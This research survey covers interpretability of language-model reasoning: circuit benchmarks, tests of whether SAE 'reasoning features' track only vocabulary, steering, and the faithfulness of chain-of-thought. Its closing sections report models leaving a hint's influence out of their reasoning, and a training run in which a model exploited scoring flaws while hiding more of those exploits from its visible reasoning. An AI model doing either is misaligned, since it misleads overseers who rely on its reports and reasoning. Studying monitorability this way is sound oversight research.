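When researchers each choose their own prompts, settings and measures, they can't easily tell whether a new method is better. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduced a common benchmark with four tasks and five models. One part compares methods for finding circuits, and the other compares methods for finding where a model represents a known intermediate quantity, such as the position of the right answer.

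Attribution methods, such as EAP-IG, and methods that learn which connections to switch off did best at finding circuits. Distributed alignment search did best at finding intermediate quantities. It is trained to find directions in the activations that behave as the quantity should under interchange interventions. SAE features did no better than plain neurons.

The benchmark measures faithfulness over a range of circuit sizes and scores each method by the area under the resulting curve, so a method can't rank first because of one lucky choice of circuit size. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition that used this benchmark. Two of the most effective strategies were combining several methods and filtering out components whose contribution was unstable. This suggests that reducing the variation Méloux and colleagues measured also makes circuits more faithful.

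A shared score does not show that a circuit is unique, since circuits $A$ and $B$ in the two-node network would both score perfectly. The competition's results on intermediate quantities also call for some caution. Methods with nonlinear components improved the scores substantially, but as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out, a sufficiently flexible method can match an algorithm to a network that doesn't use it. Running the winning methods on random networks would help distinguish better detection from better fitting.

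### Shared parts of a true mechanism

A component may be part of how a model adds numbers even if the model also needs it for everything else. Li and Subramani raise this possibility and suggest that training may favour general-purpose components because they help a model generalise. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belong to the circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen are MLP blocks, whose role the study does not determine. Of the three attention heads, one mostly attends to the start of the text, as heads often do when they are inactive. Another attends to the content relevant to each task, giving 34% of its attention to the digits in addition problems and 47% to the names in sentences about two people. A correct account of addition could well include this head, but it would need to explain what information the head reads and passes on, because the head's presence in the circuit doesn't distinguish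 addition from the other tasks.

This also explains why Rai and colleagues found that a circuit for addition fails on the boxes task, while Li and Subramani found that circuits are barely specific to their tasks. Rai and colleagues kept a circuit's connections and ablated the rest, so the circuit failed if it lacked anything the second task needs. Li and Subramani removed a circuit's components, which damaged every task that depends on any of them. If two tasks use mostly the same components but connections between them differ, both results should occur. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on arithmetic changes connections more than components, which fits this explanation.

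Shared components may even explain the odd result that training Llama-7B on arithmetic made it better at looking up objects in boxes. If the training improved heads or blocks that both tasks use, we should expect to find a circuit that is not specific to one task. Researchers could test this explanation by restoring the original weights in only the shared components of the arithmetic-tuned model. If it is right, the gain on boxes should disappear, but it should remain if they instead restore the weights in an equally large set of components that only arithmetic uses.

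## Do reasoning features track reasoning or its vocabulary?

Attention heads and MLP blocks serve many tasks at once, so researchers have also looked for reasoning in the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Some of these features seem to represent reasoning patterns such as backtracking or expressing doubt, but they may instead track words that are common in reasoning text. For example, a feature that fires on the word "wait" will often fire while a model backtracks, even if it plays no part in causing the backtracking.

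### How researchers choose reasoning features

Researchers usually run a model on two collections of text, one with worked reasoning and one without, and record how strongly each SAE feature fires. They call the features whose firing differs most between the two "reasoning features". For example, Chen, Plaat and van Stein's *How Does Chain of Thought Think?* compared features in two Pythia models as they solved school mathematics problems with and without a chain of thought, then swapped features between the two kinds of run.

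A common measure of the difference is Cohen's $d$:

$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_R - \bar{a}_N}{s}.$$

Here $\bar{a}_R$ and $\bar{a}_N$ are the feature's average peak activations on reasoning texts and other texts, and $s$ is the pooled standard deviation. If a feature's peak activation averages 6 on reasoning texts and 4 on the others, and $s$ is 2, then $d$ is 1. By convention, a $d$ of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

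A large $d$ shows that a feature separates the two collections, but not why. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two sentences. "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" backtracks without the word "wait", while "Please wait by the entrance" has the word but no backtracking. A feature for backtracking should fire only on the first sentence, and a feature for the word only on the second. In a collection where most backtracking begins with "wait", both features would get a high $d$.

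### What steering changed

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, deliberately used vocabulary to find candidate reasoning features. They compared R1's solutions with reference solutions to the same problems and chose ten words that R1 uses far more often and that signal doubt, reflection or a new approach. They then scored the 65,536 features of an SAE trained on layer 19 of R1-Distill-Llama-8B. A feature scores highly if it accounts for a larger share of the total activation near these words (from two tokens before to three after) than elsewhere, and if it responds to many of the ten words instead of one or two. They inspected the top 200 features by hand and kept 46 that seemed to follow uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

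To test whether these features affect reasoning, they added each one to the model's activations at twice its maximum natural strength. On MATH-500, accuracy rose by at least 0.5 points for 9 features, stayed level or fell by up to 2 points for 29, and fell by up to 4 points for the other 8. They then ran further tests on the nine best features and one that shortened the answers. The table gives accuracy by majority vote over four answers and the average reasoning length in thousands of tokens.

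| Feature amplified | AIME 2024 | Length | MATH-500 | Length | GPQA Diamond | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 12.4 | 93.2 | 3.9 | 50.0 | 7.9 |
| 61104 | 66.7 | 12.0 | 95.0 | 3.6 | 53.0 | 7.5 |
| 4395 | 56.7 | 14.7 | 95.4 | 4.1 | 52.0 | 8.5 |
| 16778 | 56.7 | 14.1 | 94.0 | 4.7 | 51.0 | 9.0 |
| 3942 | 56.7 | 11.1 | 93.0 | 3.4 | 46.5 | 6.7 |

The paper's summary reports a gain of 2.2 points on MATH-500 and 20.5% longer reasoning, but these figures come from different features (4395 and 16778). Feature 61104 gave the largest gain on AIME while making the reasoning slightly shorter on all three tests, so longer reasoning alone can't explain the gains.

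The gains may also be smaller than they look. The largest gain on AIME is four extra problems out of 30, from the best of ten features. The MATH-500 results are biased in favour of the nine features tested, because the researchers had picked them for doing well on that test. Six of the seven features in the published table beat the unsteered model on every test, but they are all compared with the same unsteered run, so an unlucky run would make every feature look helpful. Amplifying randomly chosen features would have shown how much of the gain is specific to these ones.

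Galichin and colleagues also argue that the features exist only in reasoning models. None of the 46 appeared in an SAE trained on the base model, and only 4% appeared after further training on reasoning text. When they switched both the text and the model, 51 to 60% appeared. However, only this last SAE's training matches that of the SAE in which they found the features, so the two should be the most similar whether or not the features exist only in reasoning models. They counted a feature as present if some direction in the SAE had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it, and they acknowledge that this misses features that fine-tuning has rotated.

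Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) used steering vectors instead of an SAE in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*. They had GPT-4o label the passages of 500 reasoning chains by the model's behaviour, such as deducing, testing an example or backtracking. They made a steering vector for each behaviour from the activations in the passages with that label and at the token just before each passage. They then steered three distilled models with these vectors on 50 new problems.

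Adding a vector increased the share of text that GPT-4o labelled with the matching behaviour, and subtracting it reduced that share. One model was asked for the chance of drawing exactly two hearts in three cards. When the vector for adding knowledge was applied, the model began by going through the four suits and explaining why combinations matter. Most of the vectors point in clearly different directions, although those for backtracking and uncertainty are somewhat similar.

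This is good evidence that the directions influence the models' written reasoning, but weaker evidence that they represent the behaviours, because a vector that only made the model write "Wait, perhaps" would also lead to more text being labelled as backtracking. Venhoff and colleagues excluded the crudest cases by avoiding early layers of the Llama model, where the vectors closely matched the embeddings of single tokens. They measured the effects using GPT-4o's labels, which they note are sometimes wrong, and not the correctness of the answers.

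### Inserting words and rewriting the reasoning

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) sets three criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. The feature must fire reliably on reasoning and much less on other text. It must not fire on ordinary text just because it contains phrases common in reasoning, such as "therefore" or "let us consider". And it must keep firing when someone rewords the reasoning without changing its logic.

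They used $d$ to pick the top 100 candidates in each configuration, which was a combination of one model, one layer and one collection of reasoning texts. The main experiments covered 14 configurations across Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Another eight used three further models or other ways of ranking the candidates. The candidates' average $d$ in the main experiments ranged from 0.68 to 1.04, so they easily met the first criterion.

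To test the second, the researchers found the tokens that most strongly activate each candidate and inserted a few of them into 500 passages of ordinary text, each 64 tokens long. They tried eight ways of doing this, including putting three tokens at the start, scattering them, and inserting short sequences. They then compared the candidate's activation with its activation on 500 unaltered passages and classified it by the largest effect. These are some of the results:

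| Model and layer | Reasoning texts | Large effect | Medium | Small | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 27 | Mathematics | 66 | 9 | 14 | 11 |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | Mathematics | 23 | 6 | 16 | 55 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | Mathematics | 46 | 12 | 19 | 23 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | General questions | 25 | 14 | 20 | 41 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | General questions | 1 | 7 | 35 | 57 |

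In the 14 main configurations, 45 to 90% of the candidates responded to the inserted tokens, and across all 22 the range was 43 to 96%. These figures include small effects, which account for most of the responsive candidates in the Gemma 2 models. A $d$ of 0.2 means that the average activation moves by only a fifth of a standard deviation, so a candidate can count as responsive while firing much less strongly than it does on reasoning.

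The results for activation size are also mixed. In the main configuration with the fewest responsive candidates, the mean activation was 417 on ordinary text, 550 on ordinary text with a few inserted tokens, and 558 on reasoning. The inserted tokens therefore closed 94% of the gap in means between ordinary text and reasoning. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, so the tokens closed only about a third of the gap in medians.

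For candidates with a negligible response, Ma and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro guess what each feature detects and write counterexamples to the idea that it detects reasoning. These were either ordinary passages meant to activate the feature or rewordings of reasoning meant to leave it inactive. An ordinary passage counted if it raised the feature's activation above half of its maximum on the original reasoning, and a rewording counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten attempts to find three of each.

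One candidate reasoning feature in Gemma 3 4B fired on solutions that split a calculation into parts. Gemini produced the hypothesis that the feature responds to words such as "separately" and "individually" in step-by-step text. A passage about packing china, with the plates wrapped separately and the cups cushioned individually, activated it strongly. The feature almost stopped firing when Gemini reworded one of the original calculations as counting the minutes up to eleven o'clock and adding the full hour after that.

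Gemini examined 248 candidates in the main configurations and 126 in the others, and classified none as a genuine reasoning feature. The researchers sampled at most 20 candidates per configuration, so Gemini did not examine every one that had survived the token test. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the only model among these distilled from a reasoning model, Gemini did not examine 24 of the 64 survivors. It also reported high confidence less often for that model, in 33 of 40 classifications, compared with 203 of 208 for the Gemma 3 models.

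A simpler comparison in the paper's appendix supports the same conclusion. A general reasoning feature should be among the top candidates on both mathematics and general questions. But in the Gemma 3 models, the two top-100 lists shared only 11 to 32 features, so most candidates depend on the style or subject of the reasoning text.

The paper's steering experiment adds little evidence. Amplifying one feature of Gemma 3 12B cut its GPQA score from 37.9% to 13.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, though Ma and colleagues describe the changes as minimal. An intervention that strong probably disrupted the model's answers in general.

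These results don't directly refute Galichin and colleagues. Ma and colleagues tested the same SAE on the same model, but selected candidate features by $d$ instead of by activation around the ten words, so the 46 hand-picked features may not be among them. Running those 46 through the same tests would be an easy next step.

### Why an SAE might prefer the word

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect this outcome. They model an activation during reasoning as

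$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g.$$

The first term represents a cue, such as the word "wait", and always points in the same direction $v_1$ with strength $a$. The second represents everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next. It is random, and its total strength $b$ is spread evenly, on average, over $k-1$ other directions, so its typical strength in any one of them is $b/\sqrt{k-1}$.

The SAE's sparsity penalty, with weight $\lambda$, reduces every strength by $\lambda/2$ and turns anything weaker than that into zero. The cue pays this cost once. The varied part pays it in every direction, and the more directions it occupies, the weaker it is in each. What matters is the cut-off divided by the typical strength:

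$$u = \frac{\lambda/2}{b/\sqrt{k-1}} = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}.$$

Ma and colleagues prove that the SAE recovers, on average, at most this share of the varied part, measured by squared size:

$$\text{recovered share} \le \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}.$$

Suppose that $\lambda/b$ is 0.5 and the cue is as strong as the whole varied part, so that $a = b$.

| Directions in the varied part | $u$ | Bound on its recovered share | Exact share | Recovered share of the cue |
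|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 48% | 15% | 56% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.4% | 0.24% | 56% |

With 100 directions, the SAE keeps more than half of the cue and almost nothing else. SAEs that keep only the $K$ strongest features have a similar problem. If the varied part occupies 1,000 directions and the SAE keeps 10 features, it can recover at most about 17%.

The proof assumes the best case for the SAE, in which its dictionary already contains all the right directions. The result applies to any direction $v_1$ that stays the same from one example to the next, whether or not it represents a word. If the model represents "this approach has failed" in a single direction, the SAE should keep that direction as easily as one for a word. The theorem therefore explains why an SAE would miss reasoning that has no stable direction, but it doesn't show that reasoning lacks one. The steering vectors for backtracking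 suggest that at least one reasoning pattern has a stable direction.

### How strict the tests are

A feature that fires on particular words may still track reasoning. If someone inserted "dog" into a passage about taxes, a valid feature for dogs should fire. Similarly, "wait, but" may briefly indicate that the writer has changed course, so a feature for backtracking could reasonably fire on it. Researchers could check whether the standard is too strict by running the same tests on features whose labels nobody disputes. If most of those also failed, the failures of the reasoning candidates would be much weaker evidence that they track only vocabulary.

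Some of the counterexamples are also debatable. The passage about packing china describes a plan with ordered steps, which many people would call reasoning. In another rewording, Gemini replaced a first-person account of choosing an operation with a short statement that Jane starts with 7 stickers and gives away 4, and that subtraction gives the rest. This keeps the arithmetic but removes the deliberation, so a feature that tracks deliberation should stop activating.

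The rewordings that keep every step are stronger evidence that a feature tracks vocabulary. If a feature stops firing when a calculation uses different words but the same steps, researchers can't use it to detect that kind of calculation. But the model was only reading these texts, so the test doesn't show whether the feature contributes when the model works out its own solution. The 64-token limit also excludes features that respond only after a long line of argument has failed.

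### Features of whole passages

Ma and colleagues accept that reasoning may be spread over many features, so that no single one tracks it. How researchers train an SAE can also determine whether they find a feature that does. Wang and colleagues' SAE encodes the average activation over a passage of 32 to 512 tokens, rather than the activation at each token. Averaging removes much of what is specific to individual words and keeps what persists across the passage.

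They trained several SAEs on the same text from the base model Qwen3.5-9B and looked for the feature that best detects each of five reasoning relations, including planning and backtracking. They fixed the features and cut-offs before testing them on new passages. When they removed verbal cues from backtracking passages but kept the change of plan, the passage-level feature still detected 66% of them, while features from two token-level SAEs detected fewer than 5%. The passage-level SAE also responded little to passages that kept the cue words but no longer contained the reasoning. One token-level SAE did better than the passage-level SAE on the original passages, with the cues intact.

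So the model may still represent backtracking independently of the wording, even though the token-level features failed. But this model, too, was processing text about changes of plan rather than revising its own solution, and it had not been fine-tuned for reasoning. Nobody has yet shown that a fine-tuned model uses the passage-level feature when it backtracks.

### Whether "wait" does some of the work

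Ma and colleagues point out that amplifying a feature for "wait" can make a model produce more reflective text even if the feature represents nothing about reflection. But writing "wait" may itself lead the model to look for a mistake. The feature would then cause backtracking, even though it would be wrong to label it a "backtracking feature".

The evidence that "Wait" helps is mixed. In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) measured how likely reasoning models are to begin a paragraph with particular words. In R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, "Wait" had an average probability of 25.8% in solutions with wrong answers and 15.4% in those with right ones. "Therefore" was less likely in wrong solutions (1.6%) than in right ones (4.1%). "Wait" was also associated with wrong answers in the 14B and 7B versions. This does not show that "Wait" causes mistakes, since hard problems produce both more mistakes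 and more second thoughts.

Hwang and colleagues also tracked the probability of the correct answer over the course of a solution. This probability often jumped suddenly, and many uses of "wait" came close to the jump. Uses before the jump tended to revise the argument, while those after it tended to recheck a settled answer, so the same word can accompany a useful correction or a redundant check. Other studies they cite are consistent with this. One added "wait" to extend a model's reasoning, and another found that removing such words can make reasoning more efficient.

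In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) studied a model's internal state just before it produces the word "wait". They trained a crosscoder on R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its base model, and estimated how much each of the crosscoder's 32,768 features changes the probability of "wait" as the next token. They then steered the distilled model with the 50 features that raise this probability most and the 50 that lower it most, while it worked on the problem of finding three primes that add up to 100.

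Many features that promote "wait" soon produced only repetitions such as "WaitWait", as one would expect of features for the word itself. Features that suppress it had more varied effects, such as making the model return to its first approach or express doubt. Some of the features that matter just before "wait" therefore evidently influence the kind of step that comes next, not only the next word.

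Troitskii and colleagues amplified four features, one at a time, while the model solved 100 problems from MATH-500. All four made the reasoning 21 to 45% longer, but none clearly improved accuracy. Three left it between 79 and 84%, close to the original 81%. The fourth, which makes the word "wait" more likely, lengthened the reasoning most and cut accuracy to 61%.

The tendency to backtrack also seems to begin before the model writes a word like "wait". Ward and colleagues got stronger steering vectors from the tokens before a backtrack than from the backtrack itself. To test whether a feature affects backtracking or only its wording, researchers could plant an error in a half-finished solution, stop the model from writing "wait" or any similar opening, and amplify the feature. If the model then corrected the error more often than when other features were amplified to the same strength, the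 feature would affect more than word choice. If amplifying the feature helped only when the model could write "wait", the benefit would depend on writing the word.

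## From the circuit for one answer to reasoning over many steps

Most circuits describe how a model chooses a single token, but a reasoning model spreads its work over thousands of tokens. As Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, the model can do only a limited amount of computation in one pass through its layers, so it writes down an intermediate result and reads it back in. Part of the computation therefore depends on the text the model has written.

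If $q$ is the question, $r$ a piece of written reasoning and $a$ an answer, then

$$p(a \mid q) = \sum_r p(r \mid q)\; p(a \mid q, r).$$

The sum covers every text the model might write, but a circuit found at the answer token concerns only the last factor for one text. Suppose a model picks a good method half the time and a bad one otherwise, and answers correctly 90% of the time after the good method and 10% after the bad one. Its success depends mostly on which method it chose early in the text, but the same circuit may copy the result into the answer in both cases.

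This also makes patching harder. If researchers patch an activation early in a solution and keep the rest of the text fixed, they miss any effect the patch would have had by changing what the model writes next. If they let the model continue writing, they capture that effect, but the new text no longer lines up with the original, and random sampling would have changed some of it even without the patch.

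### A small model explained from start to finish

*Toward Mechanistic Explanation of Deductive Reasoning in Language Models* (Maltoni and Ferrara, 2025) gives the fullest account of multi-step reasoning in a language model, but the model is tiny. It is a transformer trained from scratch to decide whether one rule follows from five others, such as whether A→F follows from C→D, A→B, B→C, E→F and D→E. The model first writes the chain in order, as "A>B,B>C,C>D,D>E,E>F", and then outputs 1 for yes or 0 for no.

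With 20 letters to choose from, about 469 billion problems are possible. The model trained on 3,072 of them and solved practically all of the 1,024 validation problems, getting every character of the output right, so it can't simply have memorised the answers. It has two layers with one attention head each, no MLP blocks, and 144,384 parameters.

Maltoni and Ferrara explain its output in three parts:

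- **Completing a rule.** When the model has written "A>", it needs the letter that A leads to. The first layer copies A to the position of the ">", and copies the first letter of each given rule to the position of that rule's second letter. At the ">", the second layer looks for a position marked with A, finds the B of A→B, and outputs it.
- **Finding the next rule.** After "A>B,", the first layer copies B to the position of the comma. The second layer looks for a given rule that starts with B and outputs B, which begins the next rule in the chain.
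- **Giving the verdict.** The first layer copies F, the letter the chain has to reach, to the last position before the verdict. The second layer checks whether any rule in the written chain ends in F.

The model uses induction heads, the mechanism that continues A B C A B with C, both to complete rules and to find them. It relies heavily on the text it has already written, because it finds each new rule by reading the last letter it wrote. When the researchers asked for only the verdict, a larger version with six layers and ten times as much training data memorised the training problems and did little better than chance on new ones. A model trained without written steps failed differently on an earlier, flawed dataset. It learned to count the letters, because problems whose answer was no always contained one extra letter.

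The evidence comes from inspecting attention patterns and decoding activations, without any interventions. By the standard of Barez and colleagues, the account is therefore still a hypothesis, though an unusually precise and easily tested one. If it is right, changing the first rule in the written chain from "A>B" to "A>D" should make the model continue with the rule that starts with D. The order in which the model learned supports the account. Partway through training, the model wrote every chain correctly but got only 54.7% of verdicts right, and the attention pattern that checks the chain had not yet formed.

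Few of the conditions that made this analysis possible hold for a fine-tuned general model. In the analyzed task, the rules always occupy the same positions, so the model can tell a rule's first letter from its second by position alone. Each fact is a single token. Only one path leads from the start to the goal, so the model never has to choose between branches or backtrack. Its training also prescribed the exact form of the written steps. A model with 8 billion parameters has about 55,000 times as many as the analyzed model, including those in MLP blocks, and may have learned several ways to solve the same problem. Maltoni and Ferrara expect induction heads to matter for logic in larger models too, but they have not tested this.

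### Adding one way and explaining another

In the rule task, the written steps match the computation because the model needs each one to find the next. But a model's description of its method can be wrong, and arithmetic is the clearest example. Nikankin and colleagues argued in 2024 that language models do arithmetic by combining many partial rules, not by following one general procedure. An earlier study by Maltoni and Ferrara found that a small model behaved like a statistical regressor, estimating the result from numerical values instead of applying rules to symbols.

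In 2025, Anthropic used a graph of transcoder features to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the size of the answer, combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get "near 92". A parallel path computes the last digit, where a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leads to "ends in 5". Together, the two paths give 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

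When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The graph for its answer in that conversation contained the same features as before, with no sign of carrying. According to Anthropic, this mismatch arose because the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add in a different way.

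An intervention supports part of this account. The last-digit feature is also active when the model completes certain academic references. In one, the model has to add the journal's volume number, 36, to 1959 to get the year, 1995. Replacing the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9 changed the model's answer to 1998, as the account predicts. But the graph covers only what the transcoders capture, and Anthropic says it chose to present cases where the method worked.

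Claude gave this explanation after its answer, so the example doesn't show that reasoning written before an answer is equally unreliable. If a model writes "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" before answering, it can use those words to work out the tens digit, but it may still get the 15 from a last-digit feature and a rough estimate. So the text can list the steps correctly without describing how the model carries out any of them.

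### Finding the sentences that matter

Explaining each token of a long solution separately would take an enormous amount of work and might still miss the overall plan. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) use the sentence as their unit of analysis. They analysed 20 solutions that R1-Distill-Qwen-14B wrote for hard mathematics problems, half of them correct. The solutions averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens.

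To measure how much a sentence $S$ matters, they have the model continue 100 times from just after the sentence and 100 times from just before it. From the second group, they keep only the continuations that replace $S$ with a sentence of different meaning. The sentence's importance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of final answers:

$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(a \mid S \text{ replaced})\;\|\;p(a \mid S \text{ kept})\,\big].$$

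For example, if the model answers X 90% of the time with the sentence and 40% of the time without it, and otherwise answers Y, the sentence's importance is $0.4\ln(0.4/0.9) + 0.6\ln(0.6/0.1) \approx 0.75$. A sentence that doesn't change how often the model gives each answer has an importance of zero.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, which gives 20. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 is written as 110 in binary, without a leading zero. The chance of reaching 19 fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model decided to convert the number to decimal first. Making the model answer immediately after each sentence, as some earlier studies did, misses the importance of sentence 13 because the model has not yet done the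 calculation.

Across the 20 solutions, sentences that set a plan or expressed doubt, including backtracking, scored as more important than calculations. A calculation can be essential to the answer and still score low, because the model almost always carries it out once it has chosen the plan.

Resampling captures effects that pass through the text, which patching with a fixed text misses, but it doesn't show what happens inside the model. To study that, Bogdan and colleagues looked for "receiver heads", which concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences. Ablating these heads lowered accuracy more than ablating random ones, which supports a location claim. In a third method, they blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how this changed the predictions for each later sentence.

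The three methods agree only modestly. Sentences that receive more attention from receiver heads tend to have larger effects in resampling, but the correlation is 0.22. The results of blocking attention and resampling have a correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider this substantial, since resampling is noisy and also counts indirect effects, but a sentence's score on one method is still a poor predictor of its score on another. Blocking attention also puts the model in a state that never occurs in ordinary use.

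### From the reasoning to the answer

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *From Reasoning to Answer*, studied whether the final answer uses the reasoning before it in three distilled R1 models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They found attention heads in the middle layers, which they call reasoning-focus heads, whose attention moves from the start of the reasoning towards the end as the model writes its answer.

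In one failed algebra problem, the model dropped a constant of −24 and wrote that "C is 0". Just before this, one such attention head was attending strongly to an earlier remark that $0r^3$ is zero and can be ignored. The model may have confused the two terms. But this is a single attention pattern, and the researchers did not switch the head off to see whether the mistake went away.

Their interventions used pairs of simple questions, such as whether a pentagon has 5 or 6 sides and the same question about a hexagon. They copied the activation at the answer word from one run's reasoning into the other run. This closed at most about half of the gap between the two runs, measured by the difference between the model's scores for the two possible answers. If the two runs favoured their answers equally strongly, closing half the gap would leave the model undecided between 5 and 6.

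So the written conclusion influences the answer. But because the patched word already states the result, the experiment shows only that the model carries a conclusion forward. It does not show that the model reached that conclusion by the steps it wrote. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not trace the circuit that carries the conclusion forward.

### Reasoning as switching between hidden states

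Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, try to describe a whole solution with a handful of internal states. They record the activation at the end of each sentence, in one middle layer, and compress it to a shorter vector $z_t$. They then assume that the model is always in one of $K$ hidden states and that each state has its own rule for how the vector changes:

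$$z_{t+1} = A_{s_t} z_t + b_{s_t} + \text{noise}, \qquad P(s_{t+1} = j \mid s_t = i) = T_{ij}.$$

An algorithm estimates the states and the rules together. In the 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, one of the estimated states contained most of the sentences that express doubt or check earlier work.

They compared four base models with fine-tuned reasoning models, using solutions to mathematics and general-knowledge problems. The effective number of states gives less weight to rarely used states. The last column shows how far the transition probabilities are from uniform.

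| Base model | Effective number of states | Chance of staying in a state | Distance from random switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 2.60 → 5.30 | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.39 → 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.60 → 4.65 | 0.70 → 0.82 | 0.48 → 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.00 → 5.80 | 0.78 → 0.77 | 0.43 → 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.25 → 5.59 | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.55 → 0.60 |

The last column, which Harrasse and colleagues stress because it rises in every pair, adds almost nothing to the other two. If a model stays in its state with probability $p$ and otherwise moves to one of the other states at random, its distance from random switching is exactly $p - 1/K$, where $K$ is the number of states. With the effective number of states as $K$, this formula reproduces all eight figures to within 0.02. The column is therefore no evidence that the states follow one another in any particular order.

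The evidence that fine-tuned models stay longer in each state is stronger than it appears from the table. When the researchers fixed the number of states at five, the chance of staying was higher after fine-tuning in all 12 combinations of three model pairs and four datasets. In the two pairs they checked, it was also higher on school problems that both models had solved. But each model was processing its own text, so a reasoning model that spends six sentences checking a result may stay in one state only because those sentences are alike. Running both models on the same text, as Ward and colleagues did for backtracking, would distinguish a change in the model from a change in what it writes.

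The paper's tests of cause and effect are also weaker than they sound. In the "state-swap" test, the researchers shuffled the state labels in their fitted equations, and the equations then predicted the next activation less well. This shows that the equations depend on the labels, but the researchers did not change the language model itself.

They did intervene on the language model in a second experiment, nudging a base model's activations every 20 tokens towards the reasoning model's most likely next state. Given eight new attempts at problems it had previously failed eight times out of eight, the steered base model solved 22 to 60% of them. The unsteered score of zero comes from how they chose the problems rather than from new unsteered attempts. Without steering, a model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt fails eight times in a row 66% of the time, and has a 34% chance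 of succeeding at least once in the next eight. New attempts without steering, and with random nudges of the same size, would show how much the steering helped.

The states may still be useful for prediction. One method used them, together with other signals, to choose among partly written solutions. It beat majority voting in 11 of 12 settings, by an average of 4.5 points across all 12. Harrasse and colleagues limit their conclusions to problems solved with visible written steps.

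### Does written reasoning reveal what drove the answer?

Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. This differs from the faithfulness of a circuit. In one common test, researchers give a model the same question with and without a hint. If the hint changes the answer, faithful reasoning should mention it. Chen and colleagues used this test in Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) and found that models did not always mention the hints that changed their answers.

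In one such case, from the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the problem included finding the cosine of 23,423 and multiplying it by 5, and the user said they had worked out the answer as 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8. In Anthropic's graph, the model got 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5. Inhibiting the features for "4", "5" or division by 5 moved the model away from 0.8.

Anthropic then predicted that if the model was working backwards from the hint, a different hint would produce a different intermediate result, and it did. On a similar problem that needed the square root of 64, the model wrote 8 whatever the user suggested. These results are stronger evidence than the graph alone, but they concern one artificial example in which the researchers already suspected what they would find. The graph also does not show why the model used the hint.

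*Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (2025) suggests more broadly that much written reasoning may justify an answer the model already has. When the researchers varied what the prompt showed, models depended more on seeing the final answer than on the wording of the reasoning steps, and they were poor at working out the answer from the steps alone. This explanation is plausible when the prompt supplies the answer, since copying it is easier than calculating it, but the findings are weak evidence of what a model does when it has to find the answer itself. Zhang and colleagues' distilled models did about 10% better on MATH-500 when they wrote out their reasoning, which couldn't have happened if the text were only a justification.

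### Reasoning that models don't write down

Written reasoning may reveal less as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studies how well models reason without a chain of thought and how well they can control what appears in one. Base models that predict text better, as measured by lower perplexity, can do more reasoning without writing it down. Some changes to architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase control over the chain of thought. OpenAI calls its measures of these two abilities imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

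*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, by the pseudonymous draganover (2026), collects evidence from several sources for the same link between perplexity and unwritten reasoning. It also cites reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. Such a model runs its activations through the same layers more than once before it writes a token, so it can take more steps between tokens. Safety researchers quoted in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) say that Astra reasons less in visible text.

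The UK's AI Security Institute, which has tested new models before their release, similarly reports that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

Training can also make a model mention a behaviour less often in its reasoning without removing the behaviour. Google's safety card for Gemini 4, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small experimental run in which the training process had access to the model's thoughts and could reward them. The model increasingly exploited flaws in the scoring, and the share of these exploits that it did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the thoughts, the model mentioned its exploits about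 as often as before.

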